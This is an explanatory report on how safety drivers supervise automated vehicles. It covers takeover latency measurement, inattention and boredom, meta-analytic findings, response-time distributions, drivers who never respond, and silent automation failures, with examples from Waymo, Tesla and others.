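# Measuring how safety drivers supervise automated vehicles: takeover latency, attention and boredom-driven intervention

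## What safety drivers do and how a takeover unfolds

A safety driver is a person, usually paid and trained, who supervises an automated vehicle during testing or early service and takes control when the automation fails. Developers test with safety drivers on public roads because test tracks and simulators leave out much of what happens there. This practice relies on the safety driver being able to start driving in time, which came under wide scrutiny in 2018 after an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers study this ability by measuring how fast drivers respond, where they look, how well they stay alert and when they step in. Each measure covers only part of a takeover, the transfer of driving from the automation to the human.

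### A test shift

Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, calls its safety drivers autonomous specialists, and outside transportation companies employ them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, August 2022) describes their work and recommends practices for it. Recruits take classes, practice on a closed course and train in defensive driving, then ride with a second specialist aboard. They work alone only after an assessment, and only with certain software releases.

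A shift might begin with the specialist rating their own sleepiness in a short survey. They then take the vehicle on a mission, perhaps to gather map data, break in new hardware or try new software, and may drive part of it manually. Once the automation is on, it steers, plans the path and navigates, while the specialist watches the road and the car's behaviour and stays ready to take over if a situation looks beyond the system's abilities. They sometimes also comment aloud or label what they see for the engineers. Remote staff check video of the specialist's face for signs of drowsiness.

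To take over, the safety driver presses a button on the steering wheel, or steers, brakes or accelerates firmly enough for the system to register the input. An alert signals that the driver now has control. If the driver then does nothing, a second alert may follow, because the takeover may have been accidental. For example, a pothole can jolt the driver's foot against the accelerator, leaving nobody driving the moving car.

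Some failures happen too suddenly for a safety driver's supervision to help. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, TechCrunch found that dozens of Waymo and Zoox test drivers were hurt in 2025, most commonly by abrupt braking, often for debris that was not there.

Many test cars have carried two people. Brad Ideas' 2018 blog post *Safety Drivers for Robocars* argues for this arrangement because one person can watch the road constantly while the other mostly watches the software, covers for the driver during a few seconds' rest and makes the job less boring. At Waymo, however, Favaro and colleagues found that the second specialist, who sat to the side facing forward, had a poor view of the driver's face. Specialists were reluctant to report a tired colleague, and some stopped checking themselves because they assumed the other person would speak up. The two people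 are therefore not independent safeguards, though a second person watching the road may still help.

### Other people who supervise automation

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels by how driving is divided between the human and the system. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the human supervises. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Tesla (2026) said Level 2 requires a human in the driver's seat who is prepared to take control at all times. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the user may look away until the system issues a takeover request, an alert to resume driving. At Level 4, the system doesn't need a human to take over within its set conditions.

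The levels describe what a system is designed to do, so a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a safety driver aboard, even though that driver's task looks much more like Level 2 supervision. However, a car owner using Level 2 driver assistance chose to switch it on, has usually had no special training and has no supervisor watching the video. A safety driver has training and supervision, but must also work a full shift with software whose faults nobody has yet catalogued.

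Remote assistants have a different role. Seven companies described it in letters to Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, limits its assistants to giving information and advice, and the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo reported that about 70 assistants are on duty at a time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests from the cars and do not watch for trouble. Tesla also lets its assistants drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

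Takeover latency, the time from a stated starting event to a stated driver action, should not be compared with the communication latency reported for remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, lists average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds between car and remote assistant. Those delays depend mostly on the network, while takeover latency depends mostly on the driver. Safety drivers typically fail by acting late or not at all, whereas a remote assistant can fail by giving bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

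Most takeover experiments use ordinary motorists, so their results may not fully apply to professional safety drivers. Professionals should go through the same basic sequence of seeing, understanding and moving a foot, and they should also find it hard to watch for rare events. Microsleeps occur even in airline pilots, so training does not remove that difficulty. Professionals' response times are harder to predict from these experiments. A professional with hands near the wheel and an idea of what the software gets wrong may respond faster than a motorist in a simulator, but having seen the car cope thousands of times may slow that response. Experiments built around a takeover request, the normal Level 3 case, also provide little evidence about silent failures, which the driver must notice without an alert.

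The participants in Google's early trial fall between the two groups. In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees from outside the project supervise an automated freeway-driving system after two hours of training. They knew that the system was experimental and that cameras were recording them. Favaro and colleagues report that some used their devices at length, some fell asleep at the wheel, and every participant had shown clear inattention by the end. Incautious behaviour appeared in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15 minutes.

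That sixfold gap is weaker evidence of fading attention than it looks, because a longer session also leaves more time for a lapse. Suppose the short sessions averaged ten minutes and lapses came at a constant rate. About 37% of 40-minute sessions and 65% of 90-minute sessions would then contain at least one lapse, even if attention never declined. The finding that every participant lapsed does not have this problem. It shows that instructions and a camera were not enough to prevent lapses among lightly trained staff, but not how much better a trained and actively managed workforce does.

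### From hazard to stable control

A takeover starts with a hazard on the road or a failure in the automation. The driver has to notice it, understand what it means, decide that the car will not deal with it, and act. The driver then has control but still has to stabilize the vehicle's speed and path. All of this has to fit within the time budget, the interval between the starting event and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided.

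A person driving manually brakes for an obstacle as soon as they recognise it. Before deciding to take over, a safety driver also has to judge whether the automation is about to brake anyway, and the evidence for that arrives late.

In a hypothetical case, a car travels at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a stationary object that comes into view 100 metres ahead. Time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is 100/20 = 5 seconds. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Hard braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, so it must begin within 3.75 seconds, which is the time budget. Comfortable braking at 3 m/s² needs about 67 metres, so a system that is working properly and brakes gently would start after about 1.7 seconds.

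Until then, a working car and a failed one behave identically. A driver who waits to see whether the car slows has about 2.1 seconds left to notice that it hasn't, decide what to do and reach the brake. If that takes 2.5 seconds, the car hits the object at about 26 mph. A driver who brakes at 1.5 seconds avoids the crash, but will usually have taken over from a car that was about to slow down by itself. Drivers who don't wait will therefore make some unneeded interventions.

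Different records pick up different parts of the sequence:

| Step | Main record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard or failure begins | Vehicle sensor logs and video | Faults that the software never registered |
| Driver notices | Gaze data | Looking at something without taking it in |
| Driver understands and decides | Questions to the driver; replays of what the car would have done | Reasons reconstructed after the event |
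| Driver acts | Takeover latency from pedal, wheel or button | Whether the action was the right one |
| Control passes | Disengagement log | Earlier driver inputs; accidental switches |
| Control becomes stable | Speed, braking and lane position | How close the driver came to losing control |

Vigilance measures estimate the driver's condition before anything happens, and so the chance that the driver will notice a problem in time. They therefore don't correspond to any one row. Intervention records, by contrast, start only once a driver has acted, so they omit every case where the driver should have intervened but didn't.

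Even the disengagement, the logged switch from automated to manual driving, is an inexact marker of when a driver takes over. Favaro and colleagues note that a system requiring a firm, sustained input before it hands over control will ignore accidental knocks but also delay deliberate takeovers. Two companies could therefore log different times for the same foot movement. The pothole case is worse because the log shows a takeover that nobody intended.

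### Why attention fails

Lapses at the wheel have different causes and remedies, though people often call them all distraction. A joint US-EU task force defined inattention as a mismatch between how a driver allocates mental resources and what safe driving demands at that moment. Favaro and colleagues summarise its two branches: insufficient attention, in which the driver is not alert enough overall, and misdirected attention, in which the driver is alert but focused on the wrong thing.

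Distraction belongs to the misdirected branch, as when a driver reads a message and misses a cyclist. Sleepiness belongs to the insufficient branch and usually comes from poor or interrupted sleep. Task-induced fatigue also lowers alertness, but it comes from long stretches of unchanging supervision, so a well-rested person can have it. The Waymo paper places fatigue risks under the taxonomy's sleep-related heading, which fits awkwardly with its own point that the two kinds of fatigue can occur separately and add up when they coincide. A survey about last night's sleep will miss a driver who has become less alert after two hours on an empty freeway, and vigilance can drop well before the driver feels or looks sleepy.

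Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged by what one is doing but failing to be. A bored driver can be wide awake, even restless, and may look for something to do, such as using a phone or taking the steering wheel. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it has worked well so far, and it need not involve any feeling, unpleasant or otherwise. Neither boredom nor complacency fits obviously into one branch of a two-branch scheme, because each can lower a driver's effort or send their attention elsewhere.

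The states also overlap. Drowsy drivers tend to pick up a second task, such as using a phone, to stay awake, so a camera may record distraction when the underlying problem is fatigue. Taking away the phone would then remove the symptom and might make the driver sleepier.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better technology does not remove the problem. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These include watching a process that almost never goes wrong, which people do badly, and taking over when it does, which demands unusual skill from someone who now gets little practice. Favaro and colleagues use "irony of automation" more narrowly, for drivers' tendency to pay less attention, and to become less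 able to resume control, as the automation improves. The problem Bainbridge described is harder to avoid, because even an operator who never stops watching loses practice.

According to Brad Ideas, Uber's cars reportedly needed help every 13 miles, while Google had once reported a figure of 80,000 miles. The two are not strictly comparable, but at an average of 25 mph the first means a real event about every half hour and the second means one every 3,200 hours, or eighty 40-hour weeks. The post suggests that there may be a "valley of danger" between systems so limited that drivers stay busy and systems good enough to need no one. An improvement makes the car and driver together less safe if the driver's miss probability, the share of failures needing human action in which the driver fails to intervene, rises faster than the failures become rarer. Because later prototypes give their drivers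 less to do, Favaro and colleagues object to industry guidance that these drivers may need less specialised training than drivers of early prototypes.

### Safety drivers in 2026

Driverless service has not eliminated the safety driver's job. Waymo, which carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, told Senator Edward J. Markey in its February letter that its operations create work for professional drivers who do validation. Markey's office identified Motional as a company that still typically operates with in-person supervision. Aurora has retrained some former vehicle operators as remote assistants.

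Tesla uses human supervisors in several ways. Tesla told the California state commission in January that every ride in the state has a safety driver in the driver's seat supervising a Level 2 system, because the company lacks the permits to carry passengers autonomously there. In Austin, Texas, the service opened in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat (Klender, 2026, *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*). In its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla nevertheless described the Austin service as fully autonomous since it opened. A monitor in the passenger seat has no pedals or steering wheel, so takeover latencies measured for people in the driver's seat do not apply.

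Tesla's first public robotaxi rides without a monitor aboard came in January 2026, but *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) reported that monitors were following in a second vehicle. That spring, most of the roughly 50 Austin cars still had someone in the passenger seat, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. By 20 August, the fleet appeared to be running without onboard monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

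Tesla has kept test drivers for harder conditions. Its two-seat Cybercab carries passengers without a steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla also tests the model on highways at Level 2 with a driver at the wheel, according to crash reports to the federal road-safety regulator that Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* summarised in November. Four of the eight reported crashes happened in those tests, including both crashes with injuries. This does not show that supervision made the cars less safe, because the driverless cars kept to slower roads.

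Mileage totals need the same care. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla's safety report counted 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October 2026. That count excluded the San Francisco Bay Area, where every car has a safety driver. On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was not clear whether this figure includes miles with a human supervisor.

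## How long drivers take to respond to a takeover request

Most of what researchers know about takeover latency comes from experiments in which the vehicle asks the driver to take over. Typically, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the automation drives. After some minutes, a tone sounds and a message appears on the dashboard. The alert gives the experimenter a precise moment from which to measure latency. It also prompts the driver to act, so these latencies are likely to be shorter than those of a safety driver, who may get no alert at all.

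### Where the clock stops

The standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the request to the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define the start of manual driving in two ways. Some use the moment the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel, while others use the first deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point, partly because two earlier studies found that the time to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios, which suggests that it is largely reflex.

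Researchers need a numerical threshold to decide when a driver's input is deliberate. The most common criterion, from a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, is that the driver has turned the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Zeeb and colleagues instead used a steering acceleration above 5 degrees per second squared, and some papers report only that timing stopped at any input. A driver settling their hands on the wheel may turn it slightly, which a low threshold would count as steering. A higher threshold avoids this error but records real responses later.

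A single takeover therefore has several latencies. For the doctoral thesis *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Chalmers University of Technology, Sweden), Pipkorn (2022) used video to time several of them in experiments on a test track and public roads. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it with a hidden steering wheel and pedals, an arrangement researchers call a Wizard of Oz study.

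| End point | Usual criterion | Average in Pipkorn's experiments | Slowest driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First glance | Eyes reach a chosen area | 0.7 s (to the instrument display) | 6–7 s |
| Hands on wheel | At least one hand on the wheel | 1.2–2.2 s | 8.7 s |
| Automation off | Here, two buttons held for 0.6 s | 2.9–4.1 s | 11.6 s |
| First driving input | Wheel past 2 degrees or brake past 10% | Not part of this comparison | – |
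| Stable control | No agreed criterion | – | – |

A study could therefore report a latency of either less than 1 second or about 4 seconds for an average driver in these experiments. The order of the steps also varied from person to person.

It can also be unclear when to start timing a response. In one experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so those who responded quickly may have been reacting to the obstacle rather than the alert. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest meta-analysis on the subject, excluded studies of this kind.

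### Typical latencies

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

Much of that spread comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In an experiment near the bottom of the range, drivers braked as soon as they saw a bright red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. The experiment at the top gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they used about a third of it. The meta-analysis also combined times measured to braking, steering and button presses, and it gave a group of 20 volunteers as much weight as a group of more than 100. The 2.72-second average is therefore a fair summary of the literature up to 2018, but it isn't an estimate of how long any particular driver needs. Excluding the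 34 of 520 conditions that had no takeover request barely changes the average, to 2.75 seconds.

Takeover times are very different when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers hand over and resume control in ordinary motorway conditions while either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Drivers responded more slowly when reading a newspaper, and their response times varied more.

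The 25.7 seconds probably reflects some drivers seeing no reason to hurry rather than being surprised, since requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The researchers warned against using data from emergencies to decide how much notice drivers should get before a routine handover. Using routine handovers to predict emergency responses could also mislead, since someone who takes 20 seconds to put down a newspaper on a clear motorway might well brake within 3 seconds for a stopped lorry.

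Liang and colleagues found no agreed general takeover time in the literature. Their review lists 23 influences on latency, and experiments rarely vary more than a few at once.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

The most reliable evidence on these influences comes from comparisons within a single experiment, where the simulator, instructions and end point stay the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences in mean latency across such comparisons.

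| Comparison | Average change in mean latency |
|---|---|
| Longer rather than shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Traffic rather than no traffic* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
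| Sound or vibration rather than a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

**Time budget and urgency.** Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed an earlier set of 25 studies, in which the most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, with mean latencies of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Zhang and colleagues explain this using Summala's distinction, from research on ordinary braking, between how fast people can react and how fast they are motivated to react. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so a 3-second latency under a 7-second budget doesn't show that the driver needed 3 seconds.

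The time budget has a limited effect on latency. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, but mean latencies stayed between roughly 2 and 3 seconds. Huang and Pitts (2022) found almost no difference between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds.

Pipkorn gives a reason to expect such disagreements. On the test track, some drivers got the request 18 seconds before they would have reached an obstacle and others got it 9 seconds before, but both groups took about as long to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation. Another car hid the obstacle at first, and drivers had to press two buttons before they could do anything else, so they were responding to the alert, which was equally urgent in both groups. In most simulator experiments, the hazard appears with the request and drivers can end the automation just by braking or steering, so they can wait until the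 situation looks serious. A safety driver can usually see the hazard and take over with the pedals or wheel, so the simulator results are more relevant.

Holding a phone or tablet delays a takeover far more than looking at a mounted screen does. Moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the alert, according to earlier work by Zhang's group. Listening and talking seem to cause less delay. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds with no task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. Dense traffic had a much larger effect, raising the no-task time to 3.52 seconds, presumably because drivers had more to check before choosing what to do.

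*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that long periods of passive watching slow drivers' responses and that a moderate amount of other activity can bring latencies back to normal. This matters for safety drivers because their job is largely passive watching.

A driver who is looking elsewhere can miss a visual alert, so adding sound or vibration helps a great deal. Adding a third signal helps less. Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested alerts on drivers who were watching a video and measured mean latencies of 2.42 seconds with a visual alert, 1.97 seconds with sound added, and 1.95 seconds with both sound and vibration added. Wu, Zhou and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether combining all three works better than a visual alert with sound.

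Giving drivers advance notice may speed up their response more than improving the alarm would. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, drivers took about 2 seconds to look at the road after a takeover request. When they had received a request 30 seconds earlier to start monitoring, most looked at the road within half a second. Many of them were presumably already watching it, as a safety driver should be.

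People respond about a second faster the second time they take over. Of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis, 92 tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the published latencies come from drivers who had recently practised and knew that another request was coming. These latencies probably underestimate how long first-time users would take. Safety drivers have practice, but mostly with routine takeovers, and it is unclear how much that practice helps in a rare emergency.

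Age has no consistent effect on response time. Li and colleagues (2018) measured times of 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 seconds for older ones, while Körber and colleagues found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of mean latency, so these effects multiply rather than add. Their baseline is a Level 3 system with an audible request, a driver occupied by a hands-free visual task, and an urgent situation with no other road users involved. The model gives a mean latency of 2.15 seconds for this baseline. Holding the device multiplies the baseline latency by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds. Making the situation non-urgent instead multiplies it by 1.59, to 3.43 seconds.

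The same coefficients give a rough estimate for someone more like a safety driver. For a Level 2 system, an audible request, an urgent situation and no secondary task, the model gives exp(1.062 − 0.213 − 0.466), or about 1.5 seconds. The estimate rises to about 1.8 seconds if the driver also has to take other road users into account. Both figures are group averages for mostly ordinary motorists in simulators, and both assume that the system issues the audible request.

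### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 experiments took place in a real car. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator fidelity on latency, but their high-fidelity category combined those 5 studies with 40 that used moving-base simulators. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of simulator motion than about whether simulators predict behaviour on a road.

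Evidence from roads is mixed on whether drivers respond faster there than in simulators. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites an experiment in which drivers responded faster on the road than in a simulator, and studies in which drivers became quicker over several rides. But Pipkorn describes much longer latencies in a study by Rydström and colleagues, who gave requests to untrained drivers in congested San Francisco traffic. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' records of real takeovers, though such records have their own problems. The studies differ so much in training, traffic and end points that nobody can yet give a single conversion factor from simulator to road.

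Pipkorn's road experiment had 30 participants, all Volvo Cars employees who did not work as test drivers. They drove on a public road in Gothenburg with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h and received four takeover requests each, none in an emergency. Everyone switched off the automation within 10 seconds.

Their eyes took longer to return to the road. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) classified where the participants were looking in every tenth of a second of video. When the request sounded, 37% were looking at the road ahead, and one second later 8% were. Over the first six seconds, the median share of time on the road was 34%, compared with roughly 75% when the same people drove manually. The share returned to the manual level after about 15 seconds.

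The alert itself caused much of this by showing a message and a shrinking countdown bar in the instrument display. In three-quarters of the takeovers, the driver looked at that display at least twice in six seconds. A message projected near the driver's line of sight might not have the same effect, and a real hazard ahead might have drawn drivers' eyes back sooner. Still, a driver who switched off the automation after 4 seconds would have been in charge for another 11 seconds, or about 240 metres at 80 km/h, before their attention was back to normal.

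Drivers seemed to perform better after taking control in Pipkorn's track experiments than in many simulator studies. In simulators, drivers taking over from automation have responded late, swerved or braked harder than manual drivers, and sometimes crashed. On the track, 17 drivers steered through a mock roadworks zone about as well after automated driving as in manual driving, and in a separate experiment every driver avoided a stationary object.

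Pipkorn offers two possible explanations for the difference between simulator and track results. First, simulators may lack the motion and pedal feel that help people judge how hard to brake. Second, simulator studies usually sound the request just as the hazard appears, when a manual driver can start steering immediately but a driver coming out of automation first has to look up and find the wheel. On the track, the request came several seconds before the hazard, so both groups were ready to drive when it appeared. Pipkorn can't fully separate these explanations, and drivers in the thesis also had 9 to 18 seconds in total, compared with 7 or less in most simulator studies.

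There is little evidence on professional drivers. Bazilinskyy and colleagues gave eight Dutch driving assessors 88 takeover requests in real traffic jams and analysed what they said aloud. The assessors described taking over as an immediate reflex, but the paper does not report their response times. They also kept scanning the surrounding traffic, even though a Level 3 system would have let them stop. The researchers had told them that their main task was to monitor the system, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without that instruction. The assessors also sat in the back seat and watched the road on a screen.

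### Why the mean misleads

A single slow response can cause a crash even when the average response is quick. Response times also have a long right tail, because they can't fall below zero but some people take several times longer than usual.

Researchers often describe takeover latencies with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the latency follows a bell curve. For example, if the median latency is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, the mean is 2.5 × exp(0.5²/2), or about 2.8 seconds, which is close to the average in the meta-analysis. The share of responses slower than *t* seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/2.5)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In this example, about 8% of responses take longer than 5 seconds, 2% take longer than 7 seconds, and 1% take longer than 8 seconds.

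The mean does not determine these percentages. Three groups of drivers can have the same mean and very different tails:

| Log standard deviation | Median | Mean | Slower than 5 s | Slower than 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 s | 2.8 s | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 s | 2.8 s | 8% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 2.2 s | 2.8 s | 12% | 5% |

With a 7-second time budget, the last group would run out of time about 65 times as often as the first. The last group also has the lowest median, so it would look the quickest in a report that gave only medians, even though it is the most dangerous.

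A log standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean latency was typically 1.123 times the median in studies that reported both, which implies a value of 0.48 if latencies are lognormal. The means and standard deviations that Liang and colleagues list for 28 conditions imply values from about 0.26 to 0.56. These figures provide little information about the extreme tail. Under the illustrative distribution, a latency of 25.7 seconds would occur fewer than twice in a million takeovers, yet Eriksson and Stanton observed one among 26 unhurried drivers, whose latencies clearly followed a different distribution.

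Pooling studies does not solve the problem, because the pooled data are usually averages. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds in the meta-analysis measures how much the 520 conditions differed from one another, not how much people differ within a condition. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a machine-learning model on the same data, so it predicts the mean for a group of drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with higher means also had larger standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.82, so the mean gives some information about the tail. But they caution against using their results to set a safe time budget, since accidents may come from very rare cases such as a driver who is asleep. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites Eriksson and Stanton's argument that researchers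 should report the full distribution.

The time budgets recommended in the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds, and 7 seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers. The review proposes that a car should instead predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. It estimates the buffer by subtracting typical takeover times from the budgets recommended in ten experiments. The average takeover time is 2.65 seconds and the average buffer is 6.00 seconds.

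That buffer is for a typical driver. Someone who takes 7 seconds would have only 1.65 seconds left to steer or brake. The estimate also depends on which time budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer, so the results show that more time helped but not how much is enough. Li and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by comparing buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that met a preset collision target.

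### Drivers who never respond

Some participants do nothing before the simulated crash. They have no latency to record, so researchers usually leave them out of the mean. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the published averages too low.

Mean latency does not show how many drivers failed to respond. Suppose 100 drivers each have a 7-second time budget. Ninety-four respond, after 2.6 seconds on average, and six hit the obstacle without acting. Including those six with an invented latency of 7 seconds each raises the mean only from 2.6 to 2.9 seconds.

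A better approach is to treat the six drivers as censored observations, meaning that observation ended before they responded. Their latencies are known only to exceed 7 seconds. The researcher can then report the share of drivers who had responded by each second, rising to 94% at 7 seconds. This still gives the median and most percentiles, but not the true mean, which depends on what the six would have done with more time.

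Designers need to distinguish slow responses from absent ones because a longer time budget only helps with slow ones. If a fraction *q* of drivers would never respond and a share *S*(*t*) of the rest take longer than *t*, the total share without a response at time *t* is *q* + (1 − *q*)*S*(*t*). With *q* at 1% and the lognormal example above, about 3% of drivers have not responded after 7 seconds. Extending the time budget to 15 seconds cuts this to just over 1%. Extending it further has almost no effect, so the remaining drivers need a louder alarm or a car that stops by itself.

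Leaving out late responders can also exaggerate the effect of the time budget. If response times followed the same lognormal distribution under budgets of 5 and 7 seconds, excluding drivers who exceeded the budget would give means of 2.5 and 2.7 seconds. Gold and colleagues measured 2.10 and 2.89 seconds under these budgets. Exclusion could therefore account for about a quarter of a gap that size, leaving most of it to be explained by drivers hurrying when they have less time.

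A small experiment may include no drivers who fail to respond, even when the problem is fairly common. All 30 drivers in Pipkorn's road experiment took over. If one driver in ten were prone to ignore a request, a random sample of 30 would still include none of them about 4% of the time. If one in a hundred were, the sample would include none of them about 74% of the time.

### When a fast takeover is a poor one

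Latency measures when the driver acted but not whether the action was sensible. Several simulator studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly and then braked or swerved dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short latency can be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest when a crash is close.

Researchers therefore also measure what happens after the driver responds. They commonly record whether the car crashed, its lowest time-to-collision, its greatest braking and sideways acceleration, and how well it kept to its lane. Gold and colleagues combined the two accelerations into one number, √(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ²), which indicates how much of the tyres' grip the manoeuvre used. Liang and colleagues counted 38 outcome indicators in the literature, including heart rate and drivers' own workload ratings, and found no accepted standard.

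The measures can contradict each other. Suppose two drivers are approaching a stationary object at 20 metres per second, each 100 metres away when the request sounds. One brakes after 1 second at 8 m/s² and stops 55 metres short. The other checks the mirror, brakes after 2.5 seconds at 4.4 m/s² and stops about 4.5 metres short. The first driver responds sooner and has the better minimum time-to-collision, at 4.0 seconds against 1.4, but brakes nearly twice as hard without checking behind, and so is more likely to be hit by a following car. The second driver leaves very little margin for error. Which takeover is better depends on the traffic, which neither latency nor minimum time-to-collision reflects.

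More time generally improves takeover quality up to a point. In their review, Liang and colleagues propose an inverted-U relationship, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs and then slowly get worse. The decline has more to do with comfort and trust than with crashes, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They drew the curve by hand as a hypothesis, and experiments have yet to establish its shape. Drivers' preferences also vary, and Yin and Pan (2020) found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

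A button press is an especially weak sign that someone is ready to drive. In Pipkorn's road experiment, 5% of participants switched off the automation without looking at the road ahead. Within 10 seconds of the request, all drivers had a foot on the accelerator, but they had put a foot on the brake in only 7% of takeovers. Staying off the brake was reasonable on a clear road, but it means the recorded latencies are weak evidence of how soon these drivers could have braked.

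Pipkorn suggests that a driver monitoring system, which uses a camera to estimate where the driver is looking, could keep the automation on until the driver has looked ahead. This makes sense in a car that can keep driving safely until then. In a test vehicle it could be dangerous, because a safety driver often takes over when the automation is doing something wrong, and any delay would leave the faulty system in control.

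## How quickly drivers intervene when no alert sounds

Automated driving software can issue a takeover request only for a problem it has detected. If it misclassifies a stopped lorry as harmless, or follows the wrong road marking out of the lane, no alert sounds. These silent failures matter most for safety drivers, whose job is largely to catch errors that the developer has not yet found. The latencies in the previous section are measured from the alert, so they exclude the time a driver needs to notice that something is wrong.

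*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two crashes from 2022. In October, a car using Level 2 assistance entered a curved exit ramp without slowing. The assistance switched off without warning, and the car hit the guardrail after the driver swerved at the last moment. In December, another car hit an engineering vehicle in a lit construction zone, also without warning the driver.

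The researchers then recreated similar situations on a test track with two Level 2 cars, and neither car issued a takeover request. They report minimum reaction times of 4.12 seconds for braking and 1.87 seconds for steering, but these are weak evidence of how soon a driver would notice a silent failure, because the two drivers were fully briefed and followed rules about when to act. For example, if the car neither warned them nor responded to the obstacle, they took over once time-to-collision fell to 2 seconds.

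### Choosing the starting time

A silent failure has at least three plausible starting times, and they can be several seconds apart. In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object that the driver can first see from 100 metres away. Suppose the software misclassifies the object at 150 metres, and the driver brakes at 40 metres.

| Clock starts when | Distance to object | Latency | Main drawback |
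|---|---|---|---|
| The software first errs | 150 m | 5.5 s | Includes time when the driver could not have known |
| The object becomes visible | 100 m | 3.0 s | Includes time when the driver had no reason to act |
| A working car would have begun braking comfortably | 67 m | 1.3 s | Depends on what the driver expected |

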